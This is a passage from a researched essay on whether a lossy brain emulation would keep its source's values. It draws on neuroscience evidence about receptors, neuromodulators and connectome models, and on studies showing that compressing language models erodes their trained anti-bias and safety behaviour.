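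A very large loss of cortex can have milder effects, at least in children. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire cerebral hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, leaving the brainstem and hypothalamus in place. Kliemann and colleagues (2019) scanned six adults who had the operation between the ages of three months and 11 years. All six functioned well, and their remaining hemisphere contained the same networks as in healthy people, with stronger connections between them. However, Fournier and colleagues (2008) tested a woman 30 years after surgeons had removed her right hemisphere and found that she had trouble with complex social understanding.

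Removing a hemisphere in childhood shows that human motives can develop with half the usual cortex, but not that an adult's existing values would survive the loss of the other half. A child's brain reorganises over many years after the surgery, while an emulation made from an adult scan would have no time to reorganise before someone switched it on. Kliemann and colleagues also chose patients who were doing well, and no one can say what these people would have valued with both hemispheres.

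### Are an adult's values already in the cortex?

Byrnes's argument is about a cortex that starts blank, but an adult source's cortex has already had decades of steering and may no longer need it. If the nurse's cortex stores her principle about helping strangers, a copy of her cortex might keep acting on that principle.

Anderson, Bechara and colleagues (1999) studied two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both behaved antisocially despite normal intelligence, as some people injured later do, but they also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Patients injured as adults usually reason about these questions normally, which suggests that they keep what they learned before the injury. Byrnes similarly thinks that a knowledgeable AI could lose its innate curiosity and still seek information, because it would have learned that information is useful.

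But information is useful only to an agent that wants something else. The nurse's compassion is an end in itself, so a copy that was kind only to win allies would not have her values. EVR also shows that stored knowledge is not enough. When Saver and Damasio tested him in 1991, he could still reason normally about moral problems and describe how people ought to behave, but this knowledge no longer guided what he did.

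Experiments on adult animals test the objection more directly. Luquet and colleagues (2005) killed the hunger neurons in the hypothalamus of mice. Mice that lost these neurons as newborns adapted and later ate almost normally, but adults stopped eating and starved, although they had spent their lives learning what food was and where to find it. Later work by the same laboratory traced much of this effect to a brainstem area that became overactive when it lost input from the killed neurons, so the mice may have felt too ill to eat. Either way, a lifetime of eating did not sustain the motive to eat once the steering circuits were disturbed.

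Robinson and Berridge (2013) found that wants can also change without new learning. They taught rats that a lever appeared just before a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it before they had tasted the salt again. Everything the rats had learned about the lever was bad, so they must have worked out its new value from the current state of their bodies, which a copy that kept only learned values could not do.

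Hunger and salt appetite are very different from a considered moral principle. The parenting experiment, in which killing a small group of hypothalamic cells made adult mice worse parents, comes closer. There is no comparable evidence either way for a belief like the nurse's.

A cortex-only copy would also lose some learned values. On Byrnes's account, the amygdala and striatum learn from experience, so some of a person's learned fears and many of the habits through which they act on their values would be stored outside the cortex. Both regions would have to be copied from the source, along with the cortex and hippocampus.

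If evolution fixed most of the steering circuits' rules, a standard human hypothalamus and brainstem might be enough to give a copy recognisably human motives. But people's social instincts differ, as Byrnes's example of sociopaths shows, and a mouse's hypothalamus changes with experience. With someone else's steering circuits, the nurse's copy might still care about people, but less than she does, or about different people.

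## Is a wiring diagram enough, or does motivation depend on brain chemistry?

A copy with every brain region and synapse in place could still have the wrong chemistry. Experiments on voles and the side effects of a common class of drugs indicate that chemistry can change what an animal or a person wants. But people can keep their memories and character after their brain activity stops completely, which suggests that lasting structure stores everything important. Whether a wiring diagram is enough depends largely on whether that structure is the wiring alone or also includes the molecules.

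### What microscopes show and miss

Electron microscopy shows the shapes of neurons and their synapses in fine detail. But as Zanichelli and colleagues explain, it captures very little molecular information, such as which chemicals a neuron releases, which receptors it has and how its ion channels are distributed. Different receptors look alike in these images.

Expansion microscopy can recover some of this information. Technicians infuse the tissue with a gel and make it swell, which moves the molecules apart until an ordinary light microscope can distinguish features as small as a synapse. They also add fluorescently labeled antibodies, which are proteins that bind to a particular target, so a chosen receptor glows wherever it is present. One round of staining can label about four to six kinds of protein, and repeated rounds can raise the total to about 20. The brain has many more kinds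 of receptor, so a team would have to decide which ones mattered before scanning anyone. It could not go back for the others because the brain would have been destroyed.

The molecules may survive until someone can read them. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) discusses aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes a brain chemically and then stores it at a very low temperature. This should keep proteins in place throughout the brain, but it stops all activity and lets the electrochemical gradients that power neurons run down.

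The equation for a point neuron shows why receptor levels matter. Under a steady current *I*, the cell's voltage settles at *R I* above its resting level, where *R* is the cell's resistance. Suppose a neuromodulator multiplies the effect of the current by 1 + *k ρ c*, where *ρ* is the density of its receptors on the cell, *c* is its concentration and *k* is a constant. In an invented example, the current alone raises the voltage by 12 millivolts, the cell fires at 18 millivolts above rest, and *k c* is 0.2. With a receptor density of 1, the voltage rises by 12 × 1.2 = 14.4 millivolts and the cell does not fire, but with a density of 3, it rises by 12 × 1.6 = 19.2 millivolts and the cell fires. Real neuromodulators act in more complicated ways, but the wiring in this example is the same in both cases.

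### One receptor gene in voles

Prairie voles form lasting pairs, while their close relatives, meadow voles, live alone and mate with several partners. In male prairie voles, pair bonding depends partly on the neuromodulator vasopressin. Prairie voles have many more vasopressin receptors than meadow voles in the ventral pallidum, a brain region involved in reward.

In *Enhanced partner preference in a promiscuous species*, Lim, Wang and colleagues (2004) used a virus to carry the prairie vole's receptor gene into the ventral pallidum of 11 adult male meadow voles. Receptor density there rose to about three times that of the controls, similar to the level in prairie voles. Each male spent 24 hours with a receptive female, then three hours free to choose between her and a stranger. All 11 spent more time huddling with their partner. Of the 20 controls, which had received either an irrelevant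 gene or the receptor gene outside the ventral pallidum, 12 did so, which is close to chance.

The male meadow voles with extra vasopressin receptors mated about as often as the controls and spent no more time with strangers. They approached pups sooner, but did not lick or retrieve them more. A drug that blocks one type of dopamine receptor eliminated their preference for their partners, which suggests that the extra receptors worked through a reward system that meadow voles already had.

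These voles received the gene as adults, so it did not affect how their brains first developed. Lim and colleagues concluded that the circuits for bonding were already present. Nobody mapped the voles' synapses before and after the injection, and some rewiring may have occurred in the weeks before testing. Still, probably no one could have predicted the new preference from a connectome.

Reducing the receptor has the opposite effect. In *Vasopressinergic Neurocircuitry Regulating Social Attachment in a Monogamous Species*, male prairie voles stopped preferring their partners after researchers lowered receptor levels in the ventral pallidum. But a single gene does not account for the whole difference between the species. *Comparative neurotranscriptomics reveal widespread species differences associated with bonding* reports that the vast majority of the genes analysed differed in activity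 between the two. Receptor density also seems to matter less within a species. In *Individual Variation in Social Behaviours of Male Lab-reared Prairie voles*, Vogel, Patisaul and colleagues (2018) found that males varied a great deal in how strongly they preferred their partners, but differences in social behaviour were only weakly associated with vasopressin receptor density.

The evidence on oxytocin is mixed. Drugs that block its receptor disrupt partner preference in prairie voles, which led many researchers to think the receptor was essential. In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen and colleagues (2023) used gene editing to create three lines of voles that lacked the receptor. Voles of both sexes still preferred their partners, and mothers nursed many of their pups to weaning.

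*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same laboratory, reports subtler effects. Voles without the receptor took longer to develop a preference for their partner. When they first met a potential mate, females without the receptor were less sociable than normal females, while males without it were more sociable than normal males and never struck at the female.

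These voles lacked the receptor from conception, so their brains may have developed other ways to bond. A drug that blocks the receptor in an adult doesn't give the brain that chance, and neither would an emulation that left out oxytocin. Likewise, the mice that lost their hunger neurons as newborns adapted, but those that lost them as adults starved.

### Dopamine drugs and compulsive behaviour

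The best human evidence comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease, which kills neurons that produce dopamine. Some patients take levodopa, which the body converts into dopamine, and others take dopamine agonists, which activate dopamine receptors directly. Some people on agonists develop impulse control disorders, in which they begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues studied 3,090 patients and presented the following rates at a conference, according to the medical news outlet MDedge:

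| Current disorder | Patients on agonists | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the four below | 17% | 7% |
| Compulsive buying | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Binge eating | 5.6% | 1.7% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 4.4% | 1.7% |
| Pathological gambling | 3.5% | 1.6% |

The share of patients affected at some point is much higher. In *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, Corvol and colleagues (2018) followed 411 patients for up to five years. Among patients who had no impulse control disorder at the start, an estimated 51.5% of those who ever took a dopamine agonist developed one within five years, compared with 12.4% of those who never did. Higher doses and longer treatment both increased the risk, while levodopa had no strong association with it. The disorders gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists.

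Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment*, reviewed 349 studies, most of them on Parkinson's disease. Estimates of the share of patients with some compulsion mostly fell between 15% and 35%, and the median estimate for gambling was 3.9%. Pramipexole and ropinirole, the drugs with the highest risk, act on the D2 and D3 types of dopamine receptor, which no one could tell apart from the other types in electron microscope images.

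Doctors did not assign these drugs at random, and younger patients are more prone to the compulsions whichever drugs they take. But the disease itself does not seem to be the cause. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* compares 168 newly diagnosed, untreated patients with 143 healthy people and reports broadly similar rates of symptoms in the two groups, including gambling rates of 1.2% and 0.7%, respectively. Agonists also appear to raise the risk in people without Parkinson's. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* pools studies of patients with pituitary tumours and reports that the odds of these disorders were 2.39 times as high in patients on agonists as in the comparison groups. The increase in gambling alone was not statistically significant.

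A patient who starts gambling while taking a dopamine agonist chooses differently and probably feels differently, but their considered principles may not have changed. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* describes the condition as a failure to resist an impulse. Recovery after treatment stops suggests that the brain had kept the patient's earlier motives and the drug had overridden them. An emulation with overactive dopamine receptors might resemble a patient who could never stop taking the drug, unless its engineers noticed and corrected the receptor settings.

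Asking the copy might not reveal the problem. Wolfschlag and colleagues cite a Swiss study in which relatives reported hypersexuality in 55% of patients, while only 17% of patients reported it themselves. Predicting who would be affected would also be hard, because the same drugs change some people's behaviour drastically and many others' very little.

### Signals outside the wiring diagram

Some chemical signals bypass synapses. A neuron releases them into the surrounding fluid, and they diffuse to cells with a matching receptor. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, investigated such signals in a roundworm whose wiring diagram neuroscientists have had for decades. In 113 worms, they used light to activate neurons one at a time while recording the activity of other neurons in the head. They tested 23,433 pairs of neurons and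 found 1,310 in which activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other.

Randi and colleagues compared these measurements with a model based on the connectome. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to respond more strongly, but overall the model's predictions were worse than assuming the same average response for every pair. Agreement remained poor even after the researchers adjusted the strength and sign of the connections to fit the data.

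The researchers then repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms with a defect in releasing chemicals outside synapses. Fifty-three pairs of neurons that had responded in normal worms did not respond in the mutants, so these neurons may communicate entirely outside the wiring diagram. Some of these signals took effect in under a second. The model predicted the mutants' responses somewhat better than those of normal worms, but still poorly, so the missing chemistry explains only part of its failure.

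These signals may matter less in people. Diffusion works well over the width of a worm's head, but Randi and colleagues think that a larger brain might limit how fast, strongly or far such signals act. Their worms were immobilised, and genetic changes had made them sluggish. The study measured neural activity, so its evidence about motivation is only indirect.

Byrnes collects more cases of hidden chemistry in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*. He is responding to the view, which he associates with the economist Robin Hanson, that engineers could emulate a brain by measuring how each neuron turns inputs into outputs, without understanding what any circuit is for. Hanson expects evolution to have kept the parts of a cell that carry signals largely separate from the rest of its chemistry, because that separation makes signalling robust.

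One of Byrnes's examples is the release of milk. While a mother nurses, oxytocin neurons in her hypothalamus fire together every few minutes and send a pulse of the hormone into her blood, although neither synapses nor electrical junctions link them. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and others spent decades working out how the neurons synchronise. Leng's 2008 computer model reproduced the pulses by having the neurons release oxytocin and other chemicals from their dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals. An engineer who knew what these cells were for could simply program a pulse every few minutes during suckling, but one assembling a brain one cell at a time, without knowing what the result should look like, might not realise that anything was missing.

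Byrnes also discusses metabotropic receptors. Ionotropic receptors, the simpler kind, immediately change the flow of current into a cell. A metabotropic receptor instead starts a chain of chemical reactions, which might alter how the cell's synapses learn, which genes are active or how much of a neuropeptide the cell makes. These effects can last for almost any length of time. The receptors for dopamine, oxytocin and vasopressin are all metabotropic. After locating them with antibodies, modellers would therefore still have to find out what each receptor does in each type of cell.

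In another of his examples, an animal that feels sick a few hours after tasting something new later avoids that taste. Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) found two molecular changes in the cortex that begin 15 to 30 minutes after a new taste. One fades after about three hours and the other after about eight. These changes could explain how the brain links the taste to the later nausea. Someone who tested these neurons assuming that only the last few seconds mattered would get baffling results.

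Byrnes adds that glial cells in the hypothalamus turn genes on and off in a daily rhythm that influences when animals are active. He also thinks neurons store some information in the nucleus, though he believes human learning depends mostly on synapses.

These examples mainly show why building an emulation from the bottom up would be difficult, and Byrnes does not claim that each omission would change someone's values. But the altered meadow voles suggest that a chemical error could change a copy's motives without making it incompetent. The voles mated normally, and the change showed only when they chose between two females.

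Hormones raise the question of whether an emulation also needs a body. Zanichelli and colleagues leave this open, but they list hormones among the signals that an emulation may have to receive from its surroundings. The rats that suddenly craved salt show how strongly the state of the body can affect what an animal wants. Engineers might not have to simulate the organs themselves, though. Byrnes imagines an emulation whose code includes a variable for the state of the immune system, and hormone levels could also be a set of numbers that change through the day. Someone would still have to choose those numbers. A copy with permanently high stress hormones might be more anxious than its source and so make different choices, even with the same wiring and receptors.

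### Memory and character after the brain falls silent

The case for lasting structure relies heavily on deep hypothermic circulatory arrest, a procedure in which surgeons cool a patient and stop the circulation, for example to repair a major artery. The brain's electrical activity ceases, but according to *Structural brain preservation*, this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. Some avalanche survivors have also kept both after their hearts stopped in the cold. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes roundworms that retained learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, though no independent group has repeated that experiment.

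Patients whose brain activity stops when they are cooled for surgery wake up with the same character, so character does not depend on continuous brain activity. A still image of the brain might therefore in principle contain everything an emulation needs, but it would have to include more than the wiring. Cooling leaves receptors in place, along with the cells that make dopamine and oxytocin, and these cells resume work once the patient warms up. The patients' recovery is therefore no evidence that an emulation could leave out the receptors or these cells.

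One finding suggests that a neuron's visible shape does not capture all the information it stores. Many synapses sit on spines, tiny bumps on a neuron's dendrites. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues cite research in which spines on mature hippocampal neurons vanished in the cold and reappeared in the same places when rewarmed. If this also happens during surgery, something other than the spines must store where they belong.

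Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also surveyed 312 neuroscientists about long-term memory. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that such memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Yet a majority thought that reading a memory from a preserved brain would require knowing the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. These answers are compatible because the strength of a synapse depends partly on its receptors.

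Respondents gave a median probability of 40% that someone could in theory use an animal's preserved brain, with recordings only from other members of its species, to build an emulation that reproduced the behaviour that depended on the animal's long-term memories. The median rose to 62% with recordings from the same animal. Answers clustered around 10% and 75% on the easier question of whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. Only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the other neuroscientists whom the researchers could reach took part, so the results may not represent the field.

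The survey asked about memory, and the answer could be different for motivation. A neuroscientist might reasonably believe that synapses store a mouse's route through a maze, but receptor levels help determine whether the mouse is motivated to run it.

### Could cell type reveal the missing receptors?

Engineers might be able to infer a neuron's receptors from its type instead of staining every receptor. A neuron's type strongly influences which genes it uses, and so which receptors it makes. If engineers could identify each neuron's type from its shape, its position and a few stained proteins, they could look up that type's typical receptors in a library.

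Research on worms gives this approach some support. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* presents a draft map of signalling outside synapses, based on anatomy, gene activity in single cells, and tests of which neuropeptides bind to which receptors. Most of the 53 pairs that Randi and colleagues identified have a matching peptide and receptor, so gene activity helps explain connections missing from the wiring diagram. But worms of the same sex have nearly identical sets of neurons, which makes a shared library much more reliable for them than it would be for people.

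Lim and colleagues note that no two species studied had the same distribution of vasopressin receptors in the brain, so filling in a person's receptors from a library of animal data would be risky. They also suggest that differences in the receptor's gene might contribute to differences in social behaviour between people, though this remains speculative. Even a library based on human brains would supply an average, which might suit a typical source but would leave out whatever was unusual about anyone else.

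Receptor levels can also change with experience. Prairie voles produce more of the dopamine receptor D1 after they mate. Drugs that activate this receptor inhibit pair bonding, so Lim and colleagues think the increase may prevent a bonded vole from forming another bond. A library based on unmated voles would miss this change, so a copy of a bonded vole might be more willing than its source to bond with a stranger. Byrnes quotes a related passage about how the same crustacean neuron can behave very differently in two individuals and can change its composition over time.

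The size of the error probably matters too. A threefold increase in one receptor gave male meadow voles a new preference, whereas natural variation in receptor levels among prairie voles was only weakly associated with their behaviour. A sensible compromise might be to take most receptor levels from a library and reserve the limited number of antibody stains for receptors that affect motivation and vary most between people, though nobody yet knows which receptors those are.

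## How much copying error can a neural network absorb?

Every synapse in a lossy emulation would probably be at least slightly wrong. The effect would depend on the size of the errors and on whether they share a cause, because unrelated errors partly cancel when a neuron adds up its inputs.

Suppose that a neuron sums *N* equal inputs, and that the copy gets each one wrong by a typical fraction *e*, independently of the rest. Some inputs are too strong and others too weak, so the error in the total grows only with the square root of *N*, while the total itself grows with *N*:

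relative error in the total = *e*√*N* / *N* = *e* / √*N*

With 1,000 inputs and independent errors of 10%, the total is typically off by 0.10 / √1,000, or about 0.3%. But if all the inputs come through one type of synapse, and the scan makes every synapse of that type look 5% too strong, the total is 5% too high whether there are 1,000 inputs or a million. A receptor that the scan cannot detect would cause shared errors like this.

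Averaging helps less when a few strong synapses dominate. With only ten inputs, independent errors of 10% put the total off by about 3%. Averaging also helps less when excitation and inhibition nearly cancel. If 520 inputs each push the voltage up by one unit and 480 each push it down by one, the net input is 40 units. Independent errors of 10% then add up to about 3.2 units, or 8% of the net input. If the excitatory synapses are all 5% too strong and the inhibitory ones are accurate, the error is 26 units, or 65% of the net input.

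Real scans can contain shared errors much larger than 5%. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used a map of one fly's nervous system in which Kenyon cells, neurons that help flies learn about odours, have an average of about 37 outgoing connections. In an earlier scan of a fly's brain, the figure was about 200. The newer map's makers warn that their software can miss some kinds of connection.

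### Different circuits, similar rhythms

A small group of neurons drives muscles in a lobster's stomach by firing in a repeating three-part rhythm. To test how precise the circuit's settings must be, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated 20,250,000 versions of a simplified circuit with three neurons and seven synapses. Each synapse had one of five or six strengths, from zero to the largest that would make a difference, and each neuron had five or six variants. The researchers compared the resulting rhythms with recordings from 99 lobsters.

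About 20% of the circuits fired in the right order, and 2.2% were within the lobsters' normal range on all 15 measured features, such as burst length. Some of these successful circuits were very different. In one pair with nearly identical rhythms, every conductance compared (a measure of how easily current flows through a channel or synapse) differed by at least a factor of three. Six of the seven synapses could have any of the strengths tested, but the seventh almost always had to be weak.

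So a circuit can work with settings far from the original ones. But about 98% of the combinations failed, and circuits with identical synapses produced very different rhythms when their neurons differed. A synapse could be much too strong only if something else in the circuit made up for it. Prinz and colleagues suggest that living circuits adjust themselves in this way. Nothing compensates for a scanning error like this unless the emulation also includes the processes that make these adjustments.

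Real animals vary too, though far less than the successful models. *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems* reports that any property of the equivalent circuit in crabs varies two- to sixfold between individuals. These differences are hard to see from outside because a circuit has many more settings than its output has features, so many combinations of settings give the same output. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* calls this "cryptic" variability.

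Stress can expose the hidden differences. Marder (2018), in *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance*, describes experiments in which crabs' rhythms withstood large changes in temperature, acidity and potassium, but broke down under more extreme changes in ways that differed between animals. According to *Temperature compensation in a small rhythmic circuit*, the same model circuit can withstand a drug at one temperature but not at another. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* links hidden differences to how badly an injury disrupts an animal's behaviour.

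A team that adjusted an emulation until its activity looked normal could therefore end up with settings quite unlike the source's. The copy might behave like the source under ordinary conditions but differently when panicked or drunk. A stomach rhythm is much simpler than a human motive, though, and nobody has done a comparable experiment on a circuit that stores anyone's values.

### What a fly's wiring predicts

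In Randi and colleagues' experiments, a model based on the roundworm's wiring diagram predicted signals between neurons poorly. Models of the fruit fly have done better. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated an adult fly's brain with about 127,400 point neurons. The researchers took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from a connectome and used software to predict which neurons excite others and which inhibit them. They gave all the neurons the same electrical properties and tuned only one number, the effect of a single synapse.

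When Shiu and colleagues activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's proboscis (its feeding tube) began to fire. After they shuffled the strengths of the connections, it fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. But Minnick and colleagues report that the model tolerated a 30% change in the tuned number, which scales the strength of every synapse, so an error shared by all synapses can be fairly harmless. A bias in one type of synapse may be worse because it upsets the balance between types.

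Shiu and colleagues also tested 164 of the model's predictions on living flies, and 91% were correct. This figure makes the model look slightly better than it is, because it includes a test of 106 types of neuron, only 14 of which make a real fly extend its proboscis. The model was right about 101 of them, but someone who guessed that none would have any effect would have been right about 92. Without this test, the model's accuracy was 84%.

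Some of the errors came from chemistry that the model leaves out. Activating Usnea neurons makes real flies extend the proboscis, and silencing them makes the flies less likely to respond to sugar, but the model predicted neither effect. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that these neurons need to process neuropeptides, the flies behaved as if the neurons were silent. The model also has no background activity, so it cannot show what happens when one neuron releases another from constant inhibition.

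More importantly for motivation, the model has no internal state corresponding to being hungry or full. It contains much of the circuit for eating, but not the part that makes a fly want food more at some times than others. In a living fly, hunger changes how the sugar-sensing neurons respond.

Another approach is to tune the properties that a connectome leaves out. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used machine learning to set 734 unknown parameters so that their network could detect motion. The tuned network then predicted how particular neurons in real flies respond to images.

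In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) investigated how far a connectome limits what a network can do by training artificial "student" networks to reproduce the activity of a "teacher". Each student had the same connections as its teacher but started with different neuron properties. The shared connections often did little to determine the activity, though recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons could resolve the ambiguity. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* also describes how one wiring diagram is compatible with many patterns of activity.

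This suggests that an emulation team might not need to record every neuron. But the recordings would have to come from the source's own brain, and they might not show how it behaves in situations that didn't arise during recording. For example, recording a calm volunteer in a laboratory would provide little data on how their neurons respond to a threat to their children.

### The March 2026 fly

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed. The chief executive's announcement, *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (Andregg, 2026), described the fly as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". Andregg also predicted that a successful human upload would be "aligned, with your values, memories, relationships, and moral intuitions".

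Eon had connected Shiu and colleagues' brain model to a simulated body. The 91% appears to be the accuracy of that model's predictions about neurons, not how closely the virtual fly behaved like a real one. Andregg acknowledged that the team could not trace the motor neurons because nobody had scanned the fly's body. He also acknowledged that the virtual fly could not form long-term memories.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which supports research on brain emulation, published a detailed rebuttal titled *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It points out that the body software already contained routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to switch them on. Even random signals could make such a body produce fly-like movements. The flashing neurons shown beside the fly came from Lappalainen and colleagues' visual model, which is separate from the model that controlled the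 body and does not represent any particular fly's brain.

Minnick and colleagues also cite another team that connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body, using a decoder trained to imitate real flies. The body walked like a fly. Lifelike movement is therefore very weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. The Carboncopies Foundation wants developers to compare activity inside the model with activity in a living fly, and to check whether an upload has the memories of a specific individual.

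### When a simulated fly loses its motive

Minnick and colleagues used stricter controls. They simulated 172,433 cells from a fly's brain and nerve cord, using Shiu and colleagues' settings and no training. Their virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of obstacle courses. They then rewired the network at random, keeping each neuron's number of connections and whether they were excitatory or inhibitory. The rewired fly reached only 18% of the sources, so the original's success depended on its exact wiring. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) reports a similar result in fly larvae, where the number and strength of connections determine the overall size of a response, but the exact wiring determines where the input goes.

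Even in their model, Minnick and colleagues wrote the steering rule by hand. The network computed the balance between neurons that promote approach and neurons that promote avoidance, and the rule used that balance to turn the fly towards or away from the odour. This balance is the closest thing any of these fly models has to a value.

The fly tolerated moderate random damage well. On a course with three odour sources, it reached all three when intact, 2.5 on average with a random 20% of its neurons deleted, and only 0.3 with half of them deleted. Deleting the 1% of neurons with the most synapses almost stopped its legs.

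Damage to one region had a more selective effect. When Minnick and colleagues deleted the mushroom body, which contains the Kenyon cells, the fly still walked and avoided walls, but it never reached an odour source in 20 runs. When they deleted the same number of neurons at random, it reached an average of 2.55 of the three sources. Manually resetting the approach–avoidance balance to normal in the fly without a mushroom body restored its attraction to the odour. A copy could therefore move competently while lacking a basic motive, at least in a model this simple.

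Minnick and colleagues also found a clear example of a shared error. In the model, the chemical synapses of 105 neurons in the fly's smell system excite their targets at full strength. In living flies, these neurons excite their targets largely through electrical synapses, which the connectome does not record. The error affected fewer than one in a thousand of the model's neurons, but it made 68% of the Kenyon cells respond to an odour, compared with 5–10% in real flies. Once active, most of these Kenyon cells kept firing even with no odour present.

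This error made the simulated flies learn to avoid an odour that had never accompanied punishment. The researchers simulated punishment by weakening the synapses that a real fly's dopamine neurons would weaken. None of 20 flies punished in the presence of an odour went to its source afterwards, and neither did any of the flies punished without it. When the researchers reduced the 105 cells' output to 15% of its original strength, all the flies punished without the odour went to the source, and those punished with it still stayed away.

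Missing background activity could reverse an action. The neuron DNa01 makes a walking fly turn towards the neuron's side of the body. In a model with no background activity, stimulating the left DNa01 turned the simulated fly to the right. When the smell receptors were active, it turned left, as a real fly would. The neuron steers by reducing activity on one side, which has no effect if that side is already silent.

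### Compressed language models

No one can yet compare an emulated person with the original, but engineers routinely make degraded copies of artificial neural networks. One method is quantisation, which rounds a network's connection strengths, or weights, so that they take up less memory. A weight stored in 4 bits can have only 16 values, and one stored in 3 bits only 8. Researchers can then give the original and the copy the same questions and compare their answers.

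Developers train language models to have certain dispositions, such as avoiding stereotypes about people, and these are a rough counterpart to values. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (Rath and Maliakkal, 2026) compared three models with their compressed versions on 12,148 questions that could not be answered from the text provided. A question might ask whether an old person or a young person is bad with computers, when the text gives no evidence about either. The correct response is that there is not enough information.

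Rath and Maliakkal asked each question five times and focused on those to which the original model never gave a stereotyped answer. At 8 bits, the models gave at least one stereotyped answer to 0.1–0.9% of these questions, depending on the model. The range was 2.2–5.6% at 4 bits and 6.0–21.1% at 3 bits. Because the models choose their words partly at random, repeating the test on an unchanged model would also produce a few new stereotyped answers. But the tiny changes at 8 bits suggest that this randomness explains little of the effect at 3 bits.

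General ability did not always suffer as much. At 3 bits, one model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 10%, yet the model gave stereotyped answers to 17.7% of the questions it had previously answered without bias. Another model's perplexity rose by 83%, so anyone testing that copy would have noticed a problem. Compression also made the models less consistent in giving the stereotyped answers they already gave. It seems to have disrupted learned responses in both directions, with more answers becoming stereotyped than unbiased because most had started out unbiased.

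*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) tested 50 compressed versions of ten models. In one set of conversations, 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased even where the average level of bias did not change significantly. Very uncertain responses from the original models were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

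Small errors matter most when a decision is close, just as they matter most in a neuron near its firing threshold. If brains work similarly at a larger scale, a lossy copy of the nurse might still refuse to steal from her hospital but decide differently in cases she finds difficult, and its average score on a questionnaire could still match hers.

The choice of test also matters. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, found that heavier compression weakened models' preference for stereotyped sentences, as measured by the probability of each sentence, but tended to make their written answers more stereotyped. Toxic language became less common. One model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63% to 43% at 3 bits and its bias score rose from 3.8 to 13.0, while another lost only five points on the knowledge test and showed no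 change in bias.

Rounding is a mild form of compression. Pruning deletes some of the weights, and distillation trains a smaller model to imitate the original. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared all three. The table gives some of the results as percentages of the original model's score. "Ethics" covers moral judgements and choices, and "safety" covers how the model responds to harmful requests and whether it mistakenly refuses harmless ones.

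| Original and type of copy | Knowledge | Reasoning | Ethics | Safety | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rounded to 4 bits | 100 | 87 | 100 | 98 | 68 |
| Llama, half the weights deleted | 84 | 40 | 89 | 101 | 85 |
| Llama, distilled to half the size | 95 | 61 | 86 | 84 | 75 |
| Qwen, rounded to 4 bits | 99 | 95 | 100 | 93 | 103 |
| Qwen, half the weights deleted | 90 | 79 | 98 | 77 | 58 |
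| Qwen, distilled | 92 | 57 | 95 | 72 | 124 |

Across 17 combinations of model and method, copies that kept more of their general ability also tended to keep more of their ethics score. Safety was almost uncorrelated with ability (rank correlation −0.04), and the correlations for fairness and privacy were not statistically significant. Ethics scores may track ability partly because the ethics tests have right answers, which a less capable model is more likely to get wrong.

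A score above 100 can mean that a copy is inaccurate. The distilled Qwen model did better than its original on fairness, which most users would welcome, but a copy of a person that was fairer than its source would not have the source's values.

Distillation is also less like emulation than rounding is. A distilled model learns from the original's behaviour, just as a model of a person can be trained on that person's answers. However, the distilled models in this comparison also inherited some of the original's internal structure.

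The comparison with brains is imperfect. Engineers know every weight in a language model exactly before they round it, whereas a brain scan would miss entire kinds of information, so the experiments are too optimistic in this respect. But they may also be too pessimistic, because living circuits can tolerate severalfold differences in their parts when other parts compensate.

Language models also learn restraint late in training, on top of habits absorbed from huge amounts of text. Rath and Maliakkal think compression weakens the later training and lets the older habits return. Human values do not develop in two such separate stages, so a damaged emulation might fail differently. These tests also mostly measure answers to questions, which can stay sound while behaviour changes, as EVR's case showed.

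## Would a copy that starts with the right values keep them as it learns?

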